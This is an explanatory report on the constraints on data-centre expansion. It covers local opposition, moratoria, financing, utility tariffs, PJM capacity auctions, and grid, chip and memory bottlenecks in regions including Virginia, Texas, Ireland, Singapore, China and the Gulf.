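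In November 2024, the data centre company DC Blox withdrew its application for a $500 million facility near Richmond, Virginia, after county staff and residents raised concerns about its noise and appearance. Three months later it proposed a building a third of the size, on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning. The case appears in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs.

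Environmental permits cover matters such as water use and exhaust from backup generators, and often come from a state agency. On 14 July 2026 the governor of New York, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year, according to her press release on WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order withholds only these permits, though news reports such as CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* described it as a pause on building. A project that needs one of these permits cannot go ahead without it, even if the town has approved the project.

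A developer that builds its own gas plant also needs permission for the turbines' emissions, and in some places an energy regulator must approve the plant. Data Center Watch expects such projects to attract extra opposition. Onsite power can therefore help a developer avoid the connection queue but prolong the dispute over permits. The grid operator's separate studies test only whether the network can carry the load.

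### How a surge slows the permit offices

The IEA reports that the wave of data centre applications is stretching planning and regulatory systems. A backlog can last much longer than the surge that caused it. Suppose a planning office can decide 12 large applications a year and normally receives 10. One year it receives 24, so 12 are left over, and the next applicant waits about a year before anyone opens its file. If applications then return to 10 a year, the office has time to clear only two of the old ones each year:

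12 ÷ (12 − 10) = 6 years

Hiring more staff would shorten this, but a small county may have nobody who can check a developer's claims about noise, water or electricity, and no rules for data centres. Some local governments have responded with a moratorium, a temporary ban that gives them time to write rules before they consider individual projects.

The IEA recommends streamlining permitting. That would help with the backlog but not with lawsuits, which can delay a project even after officials approve it. Prince William County, Virginia, approved the rezoning for the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway, and activist groups then filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, the plaintiffs appealed, and the project was still on hold in March 2025.

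### What the $98 billion figure counts

As evidence of local opposition, the IEA cites 20 US projects, with an estimated investment of $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. These figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, which covers late March to June. Opponents targeted 30 projects in that period, so two-thirds of those were blocked or delayed. The share of all planned projects must be lower, because the 30 include only projects that drew opposition.

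Data Center Watch builds its database from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It set out its definitions in its first report:

- A project is blocked if a local authority refuses a permit, or if the developer withdraws in response to local opposition.
- A project is delayed if its original timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause may be a longer review, a temporary refusal, a lawsuit or a change of plan.

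The definition of a delay has no minimum length, so a $5 billion project delayed by two months can add as much to the total as one delayed by three years. The summary for the second quarter of 2025 does not split the $98 billion into blocked and delayed projects. The first report, which covers roughly the two years to March 2025, lists $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed.

Even the blocked total overstates what the industry lost. A $14 billion project near Phoenix, Arizona, makes up almost four-fifths of that total. The developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning, but in August announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a different site as a separate project, so it still counts the first one as blocked. The Digital Gateway accounts for more than half of the delayed total.

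Data Center Watch warns that blaming delays on local opposition alone oversimplifies them. A developer short of power or tenants may find it convenient to withdraw when residents object. The $98 billion is therefore best read as the announced value of projects that met serious opposition and then stopped or were delayed.

### The count since then

The IEA chose an unusual quarter. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the total for the whole of 2025 at about $156 billion, which leaves only $58 billion for the other three quarters combined. The first quarter of 2026 set a record, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* reports a much lower count for the second quarter.

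| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The averages are rough, partly because developers do not always disclose a value. Still, opposition now seems to affect many more ordinary-sized projects, whereas a few very large ones dominated the total in 2025.

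The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, from 396 to 833 (Fortune, 2026). It had reached only 843 by the second quarter, according to *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The groups already covered every state except Hawaii, so there were few new places left to organise.

Cancellations looked rare in early 2026. The research firm Sightline Climate had only nine in its database in February but expected the number to rise, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, counting delays from any cause.

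The two quarters of 2026 add up to $198 billion, a large sum for six months in one country. If most of these projects are only delayed, however, the main effect is to move construction to later years or other counties.

### Moratoria and votes

In 2026, opponents increasingly won rules that apply to every project in an area, rather than fighting one project at a time. Legislators filed more than 300 data centre bills in the first six weeks of the year and proposed statewide moratoria in 14 US states, according to Data Center Watch. Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to adopt one. New York adopted a moratorium in July, halting $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

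Some local governments have acted before any developer applied. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, lists several examples from the summer:

| Place | Date adopted | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | one year | Google had proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | officials wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
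| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | six months | developers had approached neighbouring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | through 2031 | limited local water supply |

The first three are short compared with a five-year wait for a grid connection, and a developer could wait for one to end while its application moves up the queue. The Arkansas ban is long enough to send projects elsewhere. A developer also has to plan for the risk that a county that welcomes it today will adopt a moratorium next month. Developers' interest in neighbouring communities can be enough to prompt one, as it was in Superior and Harpersville.

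On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They voted against data centres in 40 of them, according to Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). These were probably places where data centres were already controversial, so the result exaggerates how unpopular data centres are nationally. A survey in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* is a better guide to national opinion, and it also found a clear majority opposed.

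The elections may also matter for Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott's halt had already delayed new connections. Gina Hinojosa, who was elected to succeed him, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end its sales tax exemption for data centres, an exemption that the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion. Before the elections, though, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides who wins.

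### Residents' reasons and the replies

Residents most often object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space. Voters in November had similar concerns about electricity costs and land use, and also wanted more local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, complained that utility customers, not the developer, pay for infrastructure improvements. Some people also oppose AI itself and see the local data centre as the one part of it they can stop.

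The opposition comes from both parties. Data Center Watch's first report found that, in districts with large proposed data centres, 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Conservatives more often objected to tax breaks and the left to environmental harm, while both worried about the grid.

The hyperscalers reply that they need the data centres to stay ahead of China in AI, but this appeal to the national interest doesn't explain why one should be built next to a particular resident's house. President Trump said more bluntly that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). Local authorities issue most of the permits, which limits what federal support can achieve.

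In response to complaints about bills, Microsoft has promised to cover the cost of the electricity infrastructure that its data centres need, and several other hyperscalers have signed a federal pledge to keep such costs off household bills, according to the IEA. The agency argues that data centres do not have to raise electricity prices, and that communities will accept them only if they see local benefits. Hochul gave bills, water and noise as her reasons for the New York pause (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). She also plans a framework for payments from developers to the places that host them. Payments might win over a council, but they would not reduce noise, and a smaller building or a more distant site may work better.

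### What the investment totals cover

The largest technology companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026:

$400 billion × 1.75 = $700 billion

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as buildings and servers. The IEA says five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production. The companies' totals include offices, warehouses and anything else they build, so not all of the money goes into data centres. The totals exclude smaller developers and the landlords who build data centres for others.

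The IEA's other figure, $3.9 trillion for 2026–2030, covers only data centres, but for all companies worldwide. It includes servers and other equipment as well as energy investment such as grid connections and backup power. It averages $780 billion a year, and the largest technology companies alone may spend nine-tenths of that annual average in 2026. The $3.9 trillion figure comes from the agency's 2025 study, which predates the latest increases in spending plans, so it may now be too low.

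### Why construction depends on lenders and investors

A company can pay for construction from operating cash, the money its business brings in after running costs. Suppose a hyperscaler generates $100 billion a year this way and wants to spend $130 billion on data centres. Savings will cover the other $30 billion for a while. After that the company must borrow, sell new shares, or rent data centres from a developer who borrows instead. Even if it rents, a lender still has to agree to the developer's loan.

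The pace of construction now depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, according to the IEA. If investors provided only $10 billion of the $30 billion it needed from them, the hyperscaler in the example would have to cut its plan by 15%, from $130 billion to $110 billion, even if its own business were doing as well as before. A small developer that borrows most of its budget might have to stop building altogether.

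A fall in a company's share price makes it harder to raise money, both by selling shares and by borrowing. A company worth $100 billion that sells $10 billion of new shares gives the buyers 9% of the business (10 ÷ 110). If its value halves first, raising the same $10 billion means giving them 17% (10 ÷ 60), and existing shareholders may refuse the sale. The company's debt also becomes larger relative to its value, which can breach the conditions of its loans, raise its interest rate and make it harder to replace old loans as they fall due.

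Finance also makes every other delay more expensive. Suppose the hypothetical 100 MW data centre costs $3 billion, of which the developer borrows $2 billion at 6%. Once it has drawn the whole loan, it pays $120 million a year in interest, or $10 million for each month that the finished site waits for a transformer. At 9%, it pays $15 million a month. A lender that expects long delays will charge more or insist on seeing the permits and the grid agreement before lending. The developer may then be unable to pay equipment deposits early enough to avoid the delay.

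By August 2026, four large US technology companies had raised their investment plans again, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear*. This suggests that they could still get the money, or expected to, but it is weak evidence about smaller developers, who would feel tighter credit first. Investors became more cautious in the second half of 2025, according to the IEA, and the fall in SK Hynix's shares by October 2026, despite record profits, shows how quickly they can lose confidence in a company whose sales depend on AI. If lenders did withdraw, the effect on electricity use would take a year or more to appear, because data centres under construction usually have their funding already.

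### Who pays for grid capacity that nobody uses

Utilities take a financial risk as well. They build lines and substations for a data centre and recover the cost through its bills over many years. If the data centre never opens, stays half empty or closes early, the utility or its other customers must pay. US utilities and regulators are therefore changing their tariffs, which in this sense are schedules of electricity charges and not taxes on imports. By the IEA's count, 24 states have approved or proposed at least some of these protections:

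- collateral, which the utility keeps if the developer does not build
- a stated schedule for how demand will rise
- a minimum bill for up to 20 years, whatever the site uses
- a fee for closing early.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on the grid for the 100 MW site and plans to recover $10 million a year for 20 years, ignoring interest. It takes $50 million in collateral, which it returns once the site opens. The minimum bill covers 80% of the requested capacity, or $8 million a year, and the exit fee equals the remaining minimum bills.

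| What happens | Unrecovered without protections | Unrecovered with protections |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never builds | $200 million | $150 million |
| The site uses only 40 MW for 20 years | $120 million | $40 million |
| The site runs at 100 MW but closes after five years | $150 million | $30 million |

In this example the protections work well once the site has opened but much less well if it never opens, so the utility would want more collateral or a later start to construction. It might also recover some of the loss by selling the capacity to another customer, which is easier where the connection queue is long.

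The minimum bill also discourages inflated requests. A developer that asks for 100 MW and uses 40 pays $8 million a year instead of $4 million. But the developer must commit to paying $160 million over 20 years, which is much longer than servers last and perhaps longer than any tenant will sign for. Lenders will treat that commitment much like debt. A hyperscaler can easily take it on, but it may reduce how much a small developer can borrow to build.

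The IEA expects these measures to protect utilities but is less sure that they will protect households. They may not cover costs from before the rules took effect, and the charges may be too low. The effect on households also depends heavily on whether a data centre pays only for its own connection (a "shallow" charge) or also for the upgrades it causes further into the network (a "deep" charge). Few states have passed laws that make data centres pay the full cost. Legislators in Georgia considered an explicit ban on passing these costs to other customers, then dropped it in favour of more flexible protections. A data centre can also subsidise other customers, lowering their bills, if it pays more than its share of grid costs.

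## Where the constraints are tightest

According to the IEA, data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity but 20–30% in some of the states, regions and metropolitan areas where they cluster. A region can use only the power that its own plants produce and its lines can bring in, so it can run short even when the country as a whole has enough.

A single site can also use far more electricity than all the homes in a nearby city. The agency studied 21 very large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW, and estimated that the smallest would use as much electricity as 600,000 households. That is about 15 times as many households as in a city of 100,000 people, assuming 2.5 people per household.

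Most data centres draw power steadily. In a sample of large British ones, average demand was 75–90% of peak demand. This makes good use of power plants and lines, but it also means a data centre needs nearly its full supply on the coldest evening of the year, when everyone else's demand is highest.

Developers still build close together because they want customers, power lines and fibre-optic cables nearby. Tax incentives, which the IEA also lists as a reason, cannot explain much of the concentration in a few US states, because at least 37 states offered them by late 2025.

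### How the IEA mapped the clusters

The agency used project data from the research company BloombergNEF. It counted existing data centres, those under construction and announced projects that had reached a credible stage. An algorithm then grouped sites using a radius of 100 km, and a group counted as a cluster if its designed capacity was at least 500 MW.

Clusters hold around 60% of the world's data centre capacity today. Their share will exceed 65% once current construction is finished, and 70% if developers complete every announced project. Over half of the planned capacity is in existing clusters, including about 65% of the capacity under construction and nearly 55% of the rest. Much of the remainder would form new clusters.

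The definition of a cluster is broad. A circle with a 100 km radius covers 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, and data centres at opposite ends of it may depend on different power lines. The largest AI sites exceed 500 MW on their own, so part of the growth in clusters reflects bigger data centres. The map is a good guide to which regions will come under pressure, but it is unreliable for individual substations.

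Of the 21 large US sites, 19 are within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people, even though AI training can run far from its users. That is a loose test, since 65 km is a long commute and 100,000 people make a small city, but these sites are clearly in places where others need the grid too. Together they already had more than 6 GW of capacity by early 2026.

The table gives the main constraint in each place discussed below. "Inferred" marks judgements based on the IEA's data or on later events, and the entry for China relies on the research group Epoch AI. Where the latest evidence dates from April, conditions may have changed since.

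| Place | Main constraint | Whose judgement | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia and the PJM grid | Generation | Inferred | November 2026 |
| Texas | Connections, and permission since August | Connections: IEA; permission: inferred | November 2026 |
| Alberta | Connections | IEA | April 2026 |
| Ireland | Generation | Inferred | April 2026 |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris | Connections | Inferred | April 2026 |
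| Singapore | Permission | IEA | April 2026 |
| Malaysia | None stands out | Inferred | April 2026 |
| China | Advanced chips | Epoch AI | November 2026 |
| The Gulf | Safety of the sites | Risk: IEA; ranking: inferred | April 2026 |

### Northern Virginia and the PJM auction

Northern Virginia is the most important data centre area in the world, and almost all the projects planned there are in or next to the existing cluster. Its grid is part of the one run by PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM is short of generation, and its capacity auction measures the shortfall.

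In this auction, PJM pays the owners of power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn for the electricity they produce. It forecasts the highest demand and adds a reserve margin, chosen so that supply should fall short on only one day in ten years. Plant owners and companies that can get customers to cut their use then offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM credits each plant with less than its full capacity, to allow for breakdowns and other problems when the grid is under stress. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and every successful seller within an area receives the same price. Electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

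The results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year runs from June to May.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve margin secured | Target margin | Total charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
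| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

The total for 2028/29 is the capacity bought in the auction multiplied by the price and the number of days:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 = $16.4 billion

Even at that price, PJM fell 6,831 MW, or 4.4%, short of its requirement. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 MW. PJM says such a shortfall does not necessarily mean power cuts, but it does mean running the grid with thinner reserves and more risk.

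The price would have been much higher without the cap. PJM agreed a maximum and minimum price with the governors of all 13 states and the federal energy regulator, according to the American Public Power Association. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* reports that the limits cover the four delivery years to 2029/30. When PJM reran the latest auction without them, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and total charges increased by $13.3 billion, but the auction secured only 77 MW more.

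Even a doubled price would probably have produced few new gas plants in time. PJM held this auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, and the wait for gas turbines is five years or more. Critics of the cap can still fairly object that the rerun used offers made under it. A lasting high price might persuade investors to build, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment.

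Transmission is a second problem for Northern Virginia, because delayed power line upgrades have reduced how much capacity the surrounding zone can import. Even so, the zone's price in the uncapped rerun was the same as in most of PJM, and only the zone around Chicago had a higher price. The generation shortage therefore affects the whole region, not just Northern Virginia.

### Data centres or market rules?

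Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. He attributes $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's charges to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them. These figures include data centres that PJM expects but that are not yet finished. The figures would be higher without the price cap, because more demand cannot raise the price once it reaches the cap.

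Others put more of the blame on PJM's rules. The steepest price jump, from $28.92 to $269.92, came when PJM changed how it credits power plants. That change reduced the supply it could count, and two new agreements to keep plants open for reliability took more generating units out of the auction, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025), a study for Washington, DC's consumer advocate. PJM's figures show that the installed capacity on offer rose from 154 GW to 171 GW that year, as Virginia's Dominion zone joined the auction, but the credited capacity fell from 149 GW to 136 GW. Part of that fall is only a change in measurement, because PJM also measures its requirement in credited capacity.

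PJM has raised its target margin too. If it had kept the 2024/25 target of 17.7%, the shortfall for 2028/29 would be 3 percentage points instead of 5.3. A higher target may be justified if PJM now understands the risks better, but it increases the measured shortfall even when the set of power plants stays the same.

In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells access to the rebuilt model, so it gains from attention to the estimate.

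The two estimates can both be right. Suppose a small grid has three power plants:

- Plant A offers 60 MW at $30.
- Plant B offers 35 MW at $50.
- Plant C offers 5 MW at $300.

Without data centres, the grid needs 94 MW. Plants A and B cover that, the price is $50, and customers pay $4,700 a day. Data centres raise the need to 98 MW. The grid then has to use plant C, every plant receives $300, and customers pay $29,400 a day. Data centres have apparently cost them an extra $24,700 a day.

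If plant B could count as 40 MW under an older rule, A and B would cover all 98 MW at $50, for $4,900 a day. By this reckoning, the rule change cost $24,500. Removing either cause would have avoided almost the entire increase, so adding the two estimates would count most of the same money twice.

The IEA also names both causes. It cites the monitor's finding on data centres, but adds that power plants waited too long for connections and that the new crediting rules lowered the value of some gas plants. The monitor had complained that PJM introduced the new design before fully testing it. The IEA also compared changes in demand and retail prices between 2019 and 2024 in several US states and other countries, and found only a weak relationship between the two. Those averages could hide local effects, and the period ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect.

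PJM blamed its first shortfall on surging data centre demand and global supply chain problems. Most likely, data centres account for most of the expected growth in demand, while the auction's rules and the scarcity of new plants determined how sharply prices responded.

### PJM's plans since the summer

After the July auction, PJM planned a one-time purchase of extra capacity. In late September the federal regulator approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The Department of Energy urged PJM to charge large new users for the generation they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). On 29 October PJM filed a new version that would allocate the costs to these users and start the purchase on 1 March 2027 (PJM, 2026).

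By then the shortage looked smaller. Utilities had lowered their forecasts for large consumers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW, 91% less than the original target of about 6,800 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). No new power plants had opened in the meantime to account for the change. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports that PJM's executives had already warned that utilities' forecasts were inflated. PJM still has to recalculate the shortfall. If the lower number holds, most of the July gap came from data centres that will open later than utilities had forecast, or not at all.

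For now, a generation shortage does not stop data centres from connecting in PJM, and all of PJM's customers share the cost and the risk. PJM's market monitor asked the federal regulator to confirm that PJM could make large consumers wait until there was enough capacity for them, but the regulator denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider. In October the regulator also rejected most of PJM's plan to cut supply to large consumers that had not brought matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

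The monitor would prefer a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for data centres that cannot supply their own generation, so that other customers do not pay for plants built for data centres that never open. But *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's regulator, finds that investors are reluctant to build both because data centre demand is uncertain and because PJM may change the rules again. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes another reform that PJM proposed in November, a single one-year study covering both large consumers and power plants.

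### Texas and Alberta

In Texas, grid connections are the tighter constraint. In January 2026, requests to connect already came to about 2.7 times the state's record peak demand. They have grown since, though many are speculative. Unlike in Virginia, most of the planned capacity will form new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin and in areas close to energy resources. These places have land and fuel, but some will need new high-voltage lines.

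In March 2026, prices for power to be delivered in northern Texas were fairly flat through to 2030, apart from seasonal swings. The IEA takes this as a sign that the market expects new solar, wind and battery projects to keep pace with demand. The prices are weak evidence, though, because they may also reflect doubt that many of the planned data centres will open, and because few people trade contracts for delivery that far ahead.

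Getting permission has been a second obstacle since August, when Governor Abbott called for a halt to new connections, although state regulators resumed work on environmental permits in November.

Alberta, in western Canada, reached the same problem by trying to attract data centres. Developers asked to connect 16 GW, more than the whole province's peak demand. To protect the reliability of the system, the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW:

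1.2 ÷ 16 = 7.5% of the capacity requested

That is enough for twelve of the hypothetical 100 MW data centres used in earlier sections, or about a quarter of one 5 GW AI site. Developers find out much sooner under a cap than in a queue whether they can get capacity. But the operator must still decide who gets it, and a developer left out has to wait, find its own power or leave.

### Ireland and the other European hubs

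Europe's established data centre hubs are Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. According to the IEA, Ireland increasingly requires large new electricity users to locate next to generating capacity. This suggests that the country is short of generating capacity as well as power lines, though the agency does not say which shortage is worse. A developer in Ireland may therefore need power plants as well as a grid connection, which is difficult where onsite gas power costs more than grid electricity and turbines take years to arrive.

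The rule works only if the generation is new. A data centre that sets up beside an existing power station and uses its output leaves less electricity for everyone else, which can raise their prices.

In the other four hubs, grid connections are probably the main problem, though the evidence is indirect. The IEA says that Europe must overcome its energy constraints to expand, and recent reforms in the European Union and Britain are aimed largely at grids and connection queues. Europe's planned capacity is also more widely spread than that of North America or Asia. This may be because developers are looking for spare grid capacity outside the hubs, but governments across the continent also want data centres of their own, so the spread does not prove that the hubs are short of grid capacity.

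The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, which means adding twice what it has now. Its planned projects add up to 2.3 times present capacity, so developers would have to complete most of them:

2 ÷ 2.3 = 87%

That is a high proportion for a list of plans, and developers would have to announce many more projects to leave room for cancellations.

### Singapore and Malaysia

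In Singapore, the government decides how much data centre capacity developers can build. It paused new projects in 2019 and ended the pause by inviting applications for 200 MW, enough for only two of the hypothetical sites. Permission is the immediate constraint, but the government limits it because resources are scarce. The IEA cites Singapore as an example of a highly constrained place where a pause can protect the power supply and prevent wasteful investment.

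Developers have proposed more than 6 GW of data centre capacity across Southeast Asia, 30 times Singapore's new allowance. Malaysia, which offers incentives for AI data centres, is a main source of that growth and one of the few countries outside the United States where they contribute much to growth in electricity demand. Some of the projects may have moved there because Singapore had no room, although the total alone does not show this.

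No single shortage stands out in Malaysia. Developers evidently get permission more easily than in Singapore, and the IEA reports no cap on grid connections like Alberta's. If developers complete a large part of their plans, grid capacity or power generation could become the limit, as happened in places that welcomed data centres earlier.

### China's shortage of advanced chips

China has the opposite problem from Virginia, with plenty of energy for AI but too few advanced chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

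Cheap, plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. If Huawei's chips needed twice as much electricity per calculation as those in Colossus 2 (an invented figure), Horinger would use 14% as much power as Colossus 2 for 7% of the computing. A new power line would add little computing at such a site unless Huawei could also supply more chips.

Two sites are too few to judge a whole country by, and China also has many smaller ones. According to the IEA, it registered 42 groups of more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025. If each chip drew 1.8 kW, as in Nvidia's Blackwell racks, a group of 10,000 would draw 18 MW, far less than the American sites of 600 MW or more.

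China is also expanding its fibre-optic network so that computers in the west can process data from the crowded east. But senior officials have warned against investing too much in data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects, so the shortage of chips is probably not the only limit on growth. Some planned data centres may have lacked customers, and the government does not want every proposal built.

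### War and the Gulf

The war that disrupted Qatar's helium exports has also put data centres in the Gulf at risk. The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, and it now considers physical security a factor that could influence where companies build.

Developers had proposed almost 10 GW of data centre capacity in the Middle East by April 2026, and the planned gigawatt-scale sites alone would have roughly ten times the capacity already installed there. Most were at a very early stage. The region has so few existing data centres that cancelling or delaying one large project could change the forecast for the whole region.

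Large sites also concentrate financial risk. Some of the largest data centres under construction worldwide will cost $20–50 billion each. Spare turbines and batteries can keep such a site running through a power failure, but they cannot protect the servers from a missile. A company could spread the same computing over several smaller sites, but it would then need more grid connections, permits and staff.

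The IEA is still tracking whether future locations will be affected. The size of these investments and the continuing crisis in the Strait of Hormuz suggest that safety is now the Gulf's main constraint. Governments there may still want data centres enough to share the risk, since many countries prefer to keep their data at home. Countries with 60% of the world's people have only 9% of its data centre capacity, so demand for new locations will remain even if investors avoid the Gulf.

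## Which constraint limits growth most

The IEA's April report does not rank the shortages. It uses the phrase "binding constraint" only for memory, which limits how fast manufacturers can make AI servers. It treats electricity as a limit on where companies can use those servers. For example, slow grid connections are pushing US developers towards onsite gas, and the European Union must overcome energy constraints to reach its target. The report's summary describes a single "scramble" for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital.

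The closest the report comes to comparing the bottlenecks is a chart that puts six shortages on one timeline from 2025 to 2031. The chart shows how long each shortage lasts, but the longest is not necessarily the one holding back growth. Lead authors Siddharth Singh and Thomas Spencer discussed the report on the agency's podcast, *Everything Energy*. The episode notes mention "a range of physical bottlenecks, including for energy".

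### Why memory and electricity can both be binding

Memory and electricity can both constrain growth, because memory limits how many AI servers manufacturers make worldwide each year and electricity limits when a given site can run them.

Worldwide, the capacity added each year equals the smallest of several supplies. In the example below, each supply is measured by the gigawatts of AI servers it could support in a year. The memory figure is an upper limit from analysts cited by the IEA, and the other three figures are assumed.

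- Memory: 25 GW
- Advanced packaging: 30 GW
- Sites with power: 28 GW
- Finance: 40 GW

min(25, 30, 28, 40) = 25 GW

Connecting more sites to power would not increase the total, because memory is the scarcest input. Raising memory output by half would lift the limit set by memory to 37.5 GW, but the total would rise only to 28 GW, or 12% more servers, because there would then be too few sites with power.

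If only 20 GW of sites had power, manufacturers could still make 25 GW of servers, but 5 GW of them would go into storage. In the same year, memory would limit how many servers were made while electricity limited how many could be used.

At a single site, many tasks run in parallel and the slowest sets the opening date. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical 100 MW data centre starts everything in December 2026. The table uses the low end of the IEA's range for a grid connection in a congested area, and the middle of its ranges for transformers and construction. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a peer reviewer of the agency's 2025 study, reports one to two years for high-end memory, so the table uses the midpoint, 18 months, for servers. The year for permits and finance before building starts and the one-year connection where the grid has room are assumptions.

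| Site | Grid connection | Transformers | Permits, finance and building | Servers | Opens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site, congested grid | 60 months | 30 months | 30 months | 18 months | 60 months |
| New site, spare grid capacity | 12 months | 30 months | 30 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Finished building with power | done | done | done | 18 months | 18 months |

On the congested grid, the data centre opens in December 2031 even if the servers arrive early. The developer could order them three and a half years after applying for the connection and still have them in time. Where the grid has room, the transformers and the building are ready at the same time, so speeding up only one of them would not open the data centre sooner. In the finished building, the opening date depends on when the servers arrive, so the memory shortage matters most.

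Grid congestion limits growth locally. If it delays a data centre, the company can send the servers to a finished site in another country, so the total number running worldwide may not fall. The grid limits growth worldwide only when companies run out of finished sites with power.

How freely companies can choose where to put servers depends on what the servers do. According to the IEA, answering users now takes much more of AI's energy than training models does. *The IEA Weighs in* suggests that this, together with the tendency to build near cities and fibre-optic networks, could favour fairly modest data centres around cities over huge remote ones. Companies would then be less free to build where there is spare power, and local grid shortages would have more effect on total growth worldwide, although smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid.

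### What prices suggest

Prices are another way to compare the shortages. Buyers will pay well above the usual price for a little more of a scarce item if the shortage is limiting their growth, but an extra unit is worth little to them if something else is holding them back.

| Item | Price change | Ways round the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | about tenfold, late 2024 to early 2026 | less memory per chip, more efficient software |
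| Generating capacity in the PJM region | elevenfold between the 2024/25 and 2028/29 auctions | building elsewhere, flexible use |
| Gas turbines | almost 50% per kilowatt in a year at GE Vernova | engines, fuel cells, used turbines, the grid |
| Power transformers | about 75% since 2019, after inflation | better use of existing units |
| Grid connection | no market price | interruptible connections, onsite power, another region |

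The price increases for memory and for PJM's generating capacity stand out, so prices do not show whether chips or power limits growth more. Both increases also have causes other than shortage. Some buyers have ordered chips before they had the electricity to run them, which raises the price of memory without adding a working server. PJM's prices rose partly because it changed how it credits power plants, and a cap has since held prices down. For developers, the main burden of getting a grid connection is years of waiting, which leaves no price to compare.

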